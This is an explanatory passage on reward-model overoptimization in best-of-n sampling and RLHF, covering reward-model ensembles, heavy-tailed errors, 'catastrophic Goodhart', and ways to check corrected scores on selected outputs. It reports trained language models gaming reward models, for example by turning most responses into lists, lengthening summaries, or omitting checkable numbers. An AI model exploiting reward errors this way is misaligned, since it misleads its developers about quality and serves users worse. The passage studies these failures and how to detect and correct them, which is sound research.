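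Afrin and Shihab also derive limits on the harm that selection can do. If v is the error variance of the mean and the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the average overstatement is at most √(2v ln n) plus any constant error that the ensemble makes on the whole prompt. The average regret is at most 2√(2v ln n), regardless of the constant error. These limits were loose in 120 simulated settings, where overstatement never exceeded 56% of its limit and regret never exceeded 12% of its limit. Both limits also depend on v, which a developer cannot learn from the ensemble's scores.

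### No rule beat the mean

Afrin and Shihab compared six methods for combining five reward models. A very small language model, SmolLM2 with 360 million parameters, wrote 32 answers to each of 320 grade-school math problems, and a program checked the answers. Afrin and Shihab chose the weights and other settings using some of the problems, then tested the methods on 120 others.

| Rule | Selected answers that were correct | Difference from the mean, with 95% interval |
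| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean of five models | 10.0% | – |
| Best single model | 7.5% | −2.5 points (−6.7 to 0.8) |
| CARE | 9.2% | −0.8 points (−5.0 to 3.3) |
| Minimum | 10.8% | +0.8 points (−1.7 to 4.2) |
| Mean with uncertainty penalty | 10.8% | +0.8 points (−1.7 to 4.2) |
| Weights chosen to reduce correlated error | 10.8% | +0.8 points (−1.7 to 4.2) |

None of the differences is statistically significant. The three rules that beat the mean each got 13 problems right, and the mean got 12. The language model solves only 3% of problems per attempt, so the test could easily have missed a modest benefit of the penalty. Even so, about 44 of the 120 problems had at least one correct answer among the 32, and no rule chose a correct answer on more than 13.

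Averaging all five reward models raised the share of correct selections by 2.8 percentage points over the average for single models (interval 0.3 to 5.8). In a separate experiment that used another reward model as the standard, going from one model to four cut the overstatement by a third with one language model and by almost half with another, but cut regret by only 10% and 16%, respectively. Averaging therefore improved the estimate more than the choice, though that experiment lacked the paired data needed to test the difference.

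### Pretraining seeds and shared habits

The standard evidence that real reward models share errors is a 2023 study by Eisenstein and colleagues. Their models are small and old by today's standards, but the researchers controlled the source of the differences between models unusually well. They pretrained five versions of Google's language model T5 at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The versions at each size differed only in the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of web text. For each task, the researchers then fine-tuned every version five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per size. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, holding a helpful conversation and writing news summaries that agree with the article.

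On held-out data from the same source as the training data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. They differed much more on selected responses. When a 3-billion-parameter model chose the best of 64 summaries, it scored its choice 2.21 points above an average summary. Models with the same pretraining scored that choice 1.96 points above average, and models with different pretraining scored it 1.68 above. An ensemble whose members differ only in fine-tuning would reveal 0.25 points of overstatement, less than half of the 0.53 that different pretraining reveals. The true overstatement is probably larger than 0.53, because all the models learned from the same human comparisons.

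In best-of-64 with the largest reward models, the ensemble with different pretraining also selected the best summaries, with a win rate of 90% under the mean rule. The cautious rules did slightly worse, at 89.5% for the mean minus the standard deviation and 88.3% for the minimum. With the smallest reward models, the mean minus the standard deviation did better than the mean, at 73.1% against 72.1%.

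In reinforcement learning, the ensembles reduced overoptimization without removing it. Eisenstein and colleagues used a larger T5 reward model to score the summaries. With the smallest reward models, cutting the weight of the KL penalty from 0.03 to 0.01 lowered the average score from −0.46 to −1.78 for a single model, and from −0.34 to −0.82 for an ensemble of separately pretrained models. Overoptimization was greater when measured with PaLM 2, a language model that had not seen the human comparisons. The T5 judge was trained on the same comparisons as the ensemble, so it probably shares some of the ensemble's errors.

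Eisenstein and colleagues then used reward models with 770 million parameters to look for habits that reinforcement learning had exaggerated. In the conversation data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses were lists. After training against the ensemble, about 50% of the language model's responses were lists. Training against three of the five members individually gave about the same share. The other two did not push the language model as far towards lists, but including them in the average did not prevent the increase.

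Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, and so did the longest passage copied from the post. In the human comparisons, preferred summaries were only slightly longer than rejected ones and copied slightly more. When the reward was agreement with a news article, the summaries became shorter and left out numbers, since a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong. All five ensemble members rewarded this, and ensembles helped little on that task.

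Eisenstein and colleagues argue that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near their training data but underestimate it far away, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. The list example fits this explanation. Lists were equally common among preferred and rejected responses, so the comparisons gave little evidence about the value of a response full of them. Five models with the same architecture and training data can misjudge such a response in the same way. Averaging their scores can't remove this shared error, and a penalty for disagreement doesn't reduce it.

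### Heavy-tailed errors

An accurate standard deviation may not be enough either, because the correction also depends on how often very large errors occur. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied scores that are the sum of a true value and an independent error, and how the average true value of responses scoring above a threshold changes as the threshold rises.

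If the errors have light tails, such as normal ones, and true values have no upper limit, the average true value grows without limit. If the errors are heavy-tailed and true values have a sufficiently lighter tail, the average true value falls back to the average of all responses. (The proof needs a condition slightly stronger than a heavy tail. Roughly, when the sum of two errors is extreme, one of them must account for nearly all of it.)

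The reason is how quickly large errors become rare. Suppose a response scores 10. If errors are normal with standard deviation 1, an error of 9 is about 13,000 times as likely as an error of 10, so the score is strong evidence that the response has some real merit. Now suppose the errors are heavy-tailed, with density proportional to 1/(1 + x²)² (Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, rescaled to standard deviation 1). An error of 9 is then only 1.5 times as likely as an error of 10, so the score contains little information about true value.

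The next table shows the posterior mean when true values are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The errors have a standard deviation of 1 in every column.

| Score | Normal errors | Laplace errors | Heavy-tailed errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.24 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.34 | 1.51 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.41 | 1.34 |
| 6 | 3.00 | 1.41 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 1.41 | 0.42 |

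Under the normal formula, the posterior mean keeps rising with the score. With Laplace errors, whose tails are exponential, it levels off. With heavy-tailed errors, it rises to about 1.5 and then falls back towards the prior mean, so a response that scores 3 is a better choice than one that scores 10. A developer who uses the normal formula with the correct variance would expect the response that scores 10 to have a true value of 5.

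This alone can make best-of-n worse as n grows. With these heavy-tailed errors, the best of 16 responses typically scores about 2.3, and the expected true value at that score is 1.3. The best of 1,000 typically scores about 7, where the expected true value is 0.6.

Statisticians know the effect from work on outliers, which Hamura (2023), in *A Simple Proof of Posterior Robustness*, traces back to a 1979 paper by O'Hagan. *Simple proof of robustness for Bayesian heavy-tailed linear regression models* (2025) shows that when the assumed errors are heavy-tailed, the posterior approaches the posterior without the outlying observations. A response has only one score, so if that score is an outlier, the posterior for the response approaches the prior.

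The opposite happens when the true values have the heavier tail. *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis* (2025) uses the example of baseball batting records. Ordinary shrinkage pulls every player towards the average by the same proportion, including exceptional ones. With a heavy-tailed prior, the more exceptional the player, the more the estimate relies on their own record. Whether to believe an extreme score therefore depends on whether extreme quality or extreme error is more common, which can't be determined from the variances alone.

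An uncertainty penalty doesn't change how responses with the heavy-tailed errors in the table are ranked, because the errors' standard deviation is 1 for every response and so the penalty is the same for all of them. For 1,000 candidates and a 5% chance of failure, a valid lower confidence bound would also need k to be about 20, compared with 4.06 for normal errors.

### Optimization when extreme scores are common

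Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, work out how fast the highest score grows with the number of candidates. They describe tails by a number θ, where the chance of an error larger than t falls roughly as exp(−t^θ). Normal errors have θ = 2, and values below 1 mean heavy tails. The average highest error among n candidates grows in proportion to (ln n)^(1/θ). Going from 16 to 1,000 candidates multiplies this average by about 1.6 for θ = 2 and by about 6.2 for θ = 1/2.

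Best-of-n makes no response more than n times as likely as before, which limits the harm. The KL penalty in reinforcement learning sets no such limit. Kwa and colleagues prove that when a reward is heavy-tailed, a language model can reach any average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting model, by very occasionally writing a response with an enormous reward.

With the heavy-tailed errors in the table, the starting model produces a response with an error above 1,000 about twice in ten billion tries. Raising that rate to one in 1,000 adds more than one point to the average score and requires a KL divergence of only about 0.014. With normal errors of standard deviation 1, adding one point of average error requires a divergence of at least 0.5. If the high rewards come from errors, the average true value hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome *catastrophic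 Goodhart*, but they don't claim that training must end this way. Other policies score just as well, and they think it more likely that both the reward and the divergence would keep growing.

Zhang, Li and colleagues propose replacing KL with Rényi divergence, which puts more weight on responses whose probability has risen by a large factor. In the example, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is about 8.5, so it would penalize the same change heavily. In their experiments with heavy-tailed rewards and with adversarial text, the Rényi penalty kept the reward closer to the gold score than KL did.

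Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, report that language models trained to stay closer to their starting point later exploited an ensemble of reward models more. The evidence is weak because they tried three settings without error bars and never tested an uncertainty penalty. Their measure of exploitation was also mostly negative and fell as low as −3 million, and their proof shows the opposite of the effect their explanation relies on.

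### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with about 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Each model scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and the larger one also scored 16,000 texts by the chat model Llama 2. The scores for the Llama texts looked approximately normal, while the larger model's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. A search for high-scoring token sequences found no extreme scores. A language model that used the best sequence 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 points of average reward, at a KL divergence of about 13.

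These results suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed too. A sample of 16,000 texts contains almost no information about events rarer than about one in 16,000, and reinforcement learning can find much rarer ones. The researchers searched only a tiny part of the possible text, and they warn that future reward models may behave differently.

If errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, optimization should keep raising the true value, but Gao and colleagues saw it fall. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on the true value. In their example, the errors average zero for every true value and have light tails. True values are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The error is zero for responses with true values outside the range from −1 to 1, and has a variance of 4 for the mediocre responses inside that range.

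In this example, the expected true value falls from about 0.88 at a score of 2 to about 0.29 at a score of 4, because a mediocre response with a large positive error is much more common than an excellent response. The limit for very high scores is 1, not 0 as Kwa and colleagues state, because a very high score most likely comes from a response near the top of the noisy range. Their conclusion still holds, because the expected true value stays bounded.

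When errors depend on the true value, the heaviness of their tails no longer predicts how bad the outcome will be. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) analyzes a case in which large errors tend to come with low true values. In that case, selecting for high scores eventually drives the true value towards zero, and lighter-tailed errors make this happen faster.

An uncertainty penalty could fix the failure in Kwa and colleagues' example. If the reported uncertainty were 2 for the mediocre responses and 0 for the others, subtracting twice the uncertainty would lower a mediocre response's score from 4 to 0, and an excellent response with a true value of 2 would win. If the developer instead reported the average uncertainty for every response, the penalty would lower all scores equally and a mediocre response would still win.

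## Checking corrected scores on selected outputs

A correction can be right for almost every response and wrong for the ones that best-of-n returns, so a developer has to check it on those. Call the selected response w, its corrected score M(w), its lower confidence bound L(w) and its true value μ(w). The correction works at a given n if

average of [M(w) − μ(w)] = 0

and if L(w) ≤ μ(w) as often as promised, for example on 95% of prompts. Random responses can't replace selected ones in this test. In the earlier best-of-16 example, a developer who assumed too wide a prior overstated the winners by 0.75 points on average, but the same mistake averaged zero over random responses.

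### Calibration for one decision

Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, study a similar problem in medicine. A company sells a model that predicts the probabilities of several skin diseases from a photograph, and hospitals use the predictions to choose treatments. The model is fully calibrated if, among all patients with the same predicted probabilities, each disease occurs at its predicted rate. The amount of data needed to verify this grows exponentially with the number of diseases. *Decision calibration* is a weaker condition that concerns only the choices hospitals make. It requires the average loss computed from the predictions to equal the average loss that actually occurs, for every loss function and decision rule in some set.

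In best-of-n, the decision is which response to keep and the corrected score is the predicted payoff, so the condition on M(w) is decision calibration for a single rule. Zhao and colleagues prove that a decision maker with calibrated predictions knows the average loss in advance, and that no rule built for another loss function in the set would do better. Both results hold on average, but not necessarily in an individual case. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that decision calibration is computationally hard to achieve even for choices between two actions. But a developer who has fixed the correction and n has only one rule to test, so they need to check only one average.

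Corrected scores can pass this test without helping to select better responses. For example, if every response to a prompt has a corrected score equal to the prompt's average true value, M(w) is right on average but the choice among responses is random. A developer should therefore also measure how much better the selected responses are than random ones.

General accuracy figures are a poor guide to that gain. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from the comparison site Chatbot Arena. The scores correlated with the reference labels at 0.47 over the whole dataset but only 0.27 within prompts, because most of the variation in both scores and labels was between prompts. Choosing the response with the highest score captured 21% of the improvement that a perfect choice would bring over a random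 one.

### Bounds after selection

*Conformal prediction* is a statistical method for the condition on L(w) that needs no assumption about the shape of the error distribution. In the simplest version, a developer measures the model's errors on labeled examples it did not train on and uses the 90th-percentile error size as the margin for new predictions. The margin covers 90% of new cases if they come from the same source as the labeled examples.

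Selection breaks that condition. *Online selective conformal inference* (2025) gives the example of a two-class image classifier whose user acts only when the method narrows the answer to one class. The miss rate is acceptable over all images but much too high among those the user acts on.

In *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022) extend the method to cases where a model chooses its own test inputs, as when a protein engineer trains a model on measured proteins and uses it to propose a better one. They weight each labeled protein by how much more likely the design procedure is to produce it than the original source was. They prove that, for any model, the resulting intervals contain the true value at the stated rate, averaged over designs. The intervals tend to widen as designs move away from the training data. In their experiments, the design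 procedure picks proteins with probability proportional to exp(λ × predicted value), the same form as the ideal reinforcement learning policy when the starting model is uniform.

For best-of-n, a response's weight is n · uⁿ⁻¹, where u is the share of the language model's responses to the prompt that score lower. Best-of-n is that many times as likely as a single draw to return the response. Most random responses get a weight near zero. By a standard approximation, m weighted examples give as much information as m · (2n − 1)/n² unweighted ones, which is 12% of m for n = 16 and 0.2% for n = 1,000. At n = 1,000, labels for 10,000 random responses would give as much information as labels for about 20 best-of-n winners.

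Labeling the winning outputs directly takes less work. If a developer applies the same fixed selection rule to randomly drawn held-out prompts, the winners all come from the same distribution, so ordinary conformal prediction works on them without weights.

### The procedure

1. Fix the correction, its settings and n.
2. Take prompts that played no part in training the reward model or tuning the correction. Draw n responses to each and keep the one with the highest corrected score.
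3. Collect fresh judgements of these winners.
4. Group the winners by reported uncertainty.
5. In each group, compare the average corrected score with the average judged value, and count how often the judged value falls below the bound.
6. Repeat with larger n, up to the largest n that will be used.

For reinforcement learning, the developer checks the tuned model's own responses instead of the winners and repeats the check at several points during training.

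The number of winners needed depends on how much the errors vary. If the error M(w) − μ(w) has a standard deviation of 1, the average over 400 winners has a standard error of 1/√400 = 0.05. An overstatement of 0.1 would then be just detectable, and one of 0.75 would be obvious. If the 400 winners are split into four groups of 100, each group's average has a standard error of 0.1. If the judge adds independent noise that also has a standard deviation of 1, the standard error for 400 winners rises to 0.07, and it takes 800 winners to get back to 0.05.

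If a bound should hold 95% of the time, it should fail for about 20 of 400 winners, and 29 or more failures would happen by chance only about 3% of the time. A noisy judge inflates the number of failures because judged values scatter more widely than true values.

The check has to include the n that the developer will use. In the earlier example where one response in 1,000 is overrated by 8 points, 400 winners would include about 6 overrated responses at n = 16 and about 250 at n = 1,000. To remove some of the chance variation when comparing different values of n, a developer can draw the largest set of candidates once and use its first 16, first 64 and so on for the smaller searches.

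Tuning a correction and checking it require separate prompts, because choosing a correction by its measured result is also subject to the optimizer's curse. If a developer tries ten equally good settings on the same 400 winners, with a standard error of 0.05 for each, the best-looking setting will appear, on average, up to about 0.08 points better than it is.

### A check from preferences

Annotators usually compare responses rather than give them values on the reward model's scale. A developer can show them each winner next to a random response from the same language model to the same prompt, in random order. Suppose the corrected scores predict that winners lead by 2 points. By the Bradley–Terry formula, people should prefer the winner 88% of the time. If they prefer it only 70% of the time, the actual lead is

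ln(0.70 / 0.30) = 0.85,

and the overstatement is 2 − 0.85 = 1.15 points. With 400 comparisons, the 95% interval for the win rate is about 65.5% to 74.5%, which puts the overstatement between 0.93 and 1.36. Preferences contain less information than values, so this interval is about twice as wide as it would be for 400 numerical judgements without noise.

The calculation assumes that the predicted lead is the same on every prompt. If the lead is 0 on half of the prompts and 4 on the other half, the average lead is still 2, but the expected win rate is 74%, the average of 50% and 98%. It is better to convert each predicted lead to a probability and compare the average probability with the observed win rate.

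Uncertainty about the true value also lowers the expected win rate. For a lead with a posterior mean of 2 and a posterior standard deviation of 1, it falls from 88% to 84%, so a win rate a few points below 88% is not evidence of overstatement.

Scores can't be converted into probabilities of correctness in the same way, because they have no fixed zero. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports that applying the logistic function to one reward model's raw scores predicted a 90% chance of being correct where the actual rate was 47%. Fitting a scale and a shift to a small set of labels can correct this. With 100 labels, the fit reduced the average calibration error of a language model that judged single solution steps from 0.073 to 0.011. A fit on mathematics problems also worked in other domains, except for code, where a judge that only reads a program can't detect that it fails a hidden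 test.

### Choosing the judge

A second reward model is the least expensive judge but often the worst, because it can share the first model's errors. If both overrate lists by 1.5 points, the measured overstatement is zero. Eisenstein and colleagues saw this risk when they measured less overoptimization with a judge trained on the same human comparisons as their ensemble than with an outside model.

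Training the judge on a separate half of the data does not solve the problem. Bastani and colleagues found 55 papers in the past decade of *Management Science* that report gains from data-driven decisions, and all but two estimated the gains with a predictive model. Researchers commonly justified this by saying that the model was accurate and calibrated, or that they had chosen decisions using one half of the data and evaluated them using the other. Bastani and colleagues constructed examples in which all of these conditions hold and the reported gain is still arbitrarily far from the truth. Training methods pull predictions towards zero where data are scarce, and they do so in the same way for two models trained on separate halves. The remedy is to observe outcomes, which for language models means collecting new judgements of the selected responses.

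Afrin and Shihab show in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that a judge can make reward models' errors seem to have more in common than they do, even if the judge's own errors are independent of theirs. If reward model j gives a response the score q + e(j), where q is the true value, and the judge gives it q + η, then model j's measured error is e(j) − η. The judge's noise η appears in every model's measured error, so it looks like an error that all the models share.

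If the models' errors are independent with variance 1, and the judge's noise η also has variance 1, the measured errors of any two models have a correlation of 0.5. A developer with five such models would conclude that they are equivalent to only 1.67 independent ones. The judge's noise affects the check on M(w) much less, because it averages out if it is unrelated to the selection.

Two judges with independent noise remove the artefact. Let e be the error of the ensemble's mean score and let η₁ and η₂ be the noise of the two judges. The developer measures the error once with each judge and multiplies the results:

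(e − η₁)(e − η₂) = e² − eη₁ − eη₂ + η₁η₂.

The last three terms average zero if each judge's noise averages zero and is unrelated to e and to the other judge's noise, which leaves the average of e². Afrin and Shihab ran a simulation with a true error variance of 0.625 and gave each judge noise with a variance of 1. The estimated error variance was 1.626 with one judge and 0.623 with two.

Afrin and Shihab then tried to turn this estimate into a guarantee for the winner of any search of a given size. They take m pairs of random responses, each pair to the same prompt, and use the difference within each pair to cancel any error that is constant for a prompt. If v̂ is the variance they estimate from these differences, the upper limit on the true variance is

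v̂ + C · √(ln(1/δ) / 2m),

where δ is the accepted chance of failure and C is 4 when all scores lie between 0 and 1. They had 80 pairs. With δ = 0.025, the second term is 0.61, and their typical v̂ was 0.017. The resulting guarantee was uninformative in all 855 cases they tried, because it was no tighter than the limit set by the range of the scores. Reducing the second term to the size of v̂ would take about 100,000 pairs.

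Checking 400 winners takes far less work than computing the certificate because it measures the result at one n directly. Computing the certificate requires inferring from random responses what any search up to a given size could find, with almost no assumptions about the errors.

Finding two suitable judges is also difficult. Afrin and Shihab compared reward models from two families, one based on Llama and the other on Mistral. Scores from the two families had a rank correlation of 0.42 on grade-school mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. The negative correlation means that at least one of the two was a poor guide to quality on the open-ended prompts. On those prompts, the average regret of the selected response was 4.0 according to one judge and 7.3 according to the other.

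The best pair of checks uses different mechanisms, such as a program that checks answers and a separate model. For open-ended prompts, a developer can have the outputs rated by people who did not label the training data, although these people may share some preferences with those who did.

The format of the judgement also matters. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores in Landesberg's test, so 67% of pairs of responses to the same prompt were tied. On 7,000 matched pairs, asking it directly which response was better cut ties from 60% to 4% and raised the share of the possible improvement it captured from 21% to 61%. The pairs included 500 easy ones that inflate the captured share, and direct comparison did not always help in tests with four candidates.

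### Calibration at the top of the ranking

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, test whether more candidates will harm the choice, for which the size of the score doesn't matter. They use the weight n · uⁿ⁻¹ to write the average true value of the selected response as

V(n) = average of Q(u) · n · uⁿ⁻¹ over u from 0 to 1,

where Q(u) is the average true value of responses that outscore a share u of the others. At n = 64, almost half of the winners come from the top 1% of scores. A reward model that is wrong only in that 1% can therefore spoil the selection without noticeably changing its average accuracy.

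They prove that V can't have more turning points than Q. If Q rises and then falls, V has at most one peak. If Q falls and then rises again at the very top, V can also rise a second time, as in the example with one overrated response in 1,000.

Their measure, the *tail excess*, is the average true value of the highest-scoring responses minus the average over all responses. A negative value means that the highest-scoring responses are worse on average than a random one. The measure depends only on the ranking, so rescaling the scores doesn't change it. For the same reason, it can't show how much a score overstates the true value.

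Gui and colleagues computed the tail excess for 13 reward models on five tasks, using public data with 32 responses to each prompt and known correct answers. For the top four responses, it was negative in 6 of the 65 model-task combinations, all on code generation. With Starling-7B and InternLM2-7B, choosing the highest-scoring of 32 programs was about 17 percentage points less accurate than choosing one at random. Even Nemotron, with 340 billion parameters, lost 7.6 points.

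To test whether the tail excess predicts when limiting n helps, they split the prompts in half. They measured the tail excess and chose a limit on n using one half, then used the other to check whether the limit improved accuracy over n = 32. It clearly did in 9 of 130 cases. Ranking the cases by tail excess put a case where the limit helped above one where it didn't 98.3% of the time.

The reward model's ordinary accuracy at ranking pairs of responses did this 97.2% of the time, and the difference is not statistically significant. The spread of the top scores, which needs no labels, did worse than chance. The study had only nine positive cases, eight of them on code, so it supports using tail excess as a warning sign but not as a replacement for ranking accuracy.

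A test with 32 candidates also doesn't show how corrected scores behave in larger searches, because a fault confined to the top 0.1% of scores has almost no effect on V until n approaches 1,000.

In another experiment, Gui and colleagues used Tulu-3 8B as the reward model to score 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems. When they gave it the answers without the questions, accuracy peaked at n = 4 and was 6 points lower at n = 256. When they put a masked question in the usual place, accuracy did not decline significantly. A developer should therefore run the check with the exact input format the system will use.

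### When the check fails

**Select less sharply.** The simplest response is to reduce n. The peak in average true value that Khalaf and colleagues look for lies where

average of r(u) · (1 + n · ln u) · uⁿ⁻¹ = 0,

with r(u) as the true value of the response at position u in the ranking. Their program, HedgeTune, solves this equation numerically.

It can also tune two softer rules. Soft best-of-n, which Hsu and colleagues also analyzed, picks a candidate at random with weights exp(λ × score). A larger λ makes it more like ordinary best-of-n. Best-of-Poisson draws the number of candidates at random for each prompt. It stays within a KL divergence of 0.007 of the ideal policy with the same average score and has only one setting to tune.

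In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues reversed the relation between score and true value among the top 5% of responses to a single prompt. From about n = 50, soft best-of-n with the right λ gave an average true value 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n did. They also used reward models trained on comparisons with 25% of the labels flipped, and found that a well-chosen n or λ kept the true value at its peak.

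Gui and colleagues' test is stronger evidence because they evaluated the limits on n with prompts they had not used to choose them. Limiting n raised accuracy by 9.2 percentage points in the six combinations with a negative tail excess, the same gain as a soft rule. The gain over all 65 combinations was 0.85 points, so it makes sense to limit n only where the check fails.

Increasing the uncertainty penalty helps only if the overstatement grows with the reported uncertainty. The table shows three possible results of the check, with the selected outputs grouped by reported uncertainty.

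| Reported uncertainty | Overstatement if the penalty is too small | If the error is the same everywhere | If the uncertainty is misleading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

In the first case, the developer can subtract one more multiple of the uncertainty. In the second, subtracting 1 from every score corrects the reported values without changing which response is selected. In the third, a larger penalty would favor the responses with the largest hidden errors even more, so the developer should reduce n or retrain the reward model.

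To correct a lower bound, the developer can divide each winner's overstatement by its reported uncertainty and sort the 400 results. By the conformal argument, using the 381st smallest as the multiplier for the reported uncertainty gives at least 95% coverage for new winners. This holds only while the selection rule stays the same. If the developer also uses the new multiplier to select outputs, the winners change and need another check.

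Evidence on whether a penalty improves selection is mixed. Coste and colleagues found that cautious rules practically eliminated overoptimization in best-of-n sampling, while Afrin and Shihab found no significant gain over the plain mean.

If the uncertainty is misleading, the reward model itself has to change. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) refits it without new labels. A reward model too simple to match human preferences everywhere will fit best on its training responses, which usually come from the starting language model. More data of the same kind won't improve the fit on the tuned model's responses. The method therefore weights each old comparison by how much more likely the tuned model is than the starting model to write both responses, retrains the reward model with these weights, and continues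 tuning. On summaries and chat prompts, this did significantly better than standard reinforcement learning and direct preference optimization.

Reweighting existing comparisons can't replace new labels after a search over many candidates. For best-of-n, the weights apply to both responses in a pair, so 46,000 comparisons have an effective sample size of about 670 at n = 16 and less than one at n = 1,000. Ackermann and colleagues avoid part of this problem by retraining in stages, and they note that flattening the weights reduces their variance but adds some bias.

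New labels are the more reliable remedy. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds in which they collected comparisons of the current language model's responses, retrained the reward model and tuned the language model again. A reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced human annotators and labeled responses to 1,000 prompts per round.

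Overoptimization decreased over the first three rounds and changed little after that. Training on all the comparisons collected so far worked far better than using only the newest ones or a fixed-size sample from every round. Restarting each round from the original language model was robust, while continuing from the latest model often failed to undo early overoptimization. Some overoptimization remained after four rounds in every design.

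If a check fails, the judged winners can go into the next training set, ideally paired with other responses to the same prompts, since the reward model learns only from differences between responses. They can't then be used to test the new reward model, so each round of retraining needs new prompts and new judgements.
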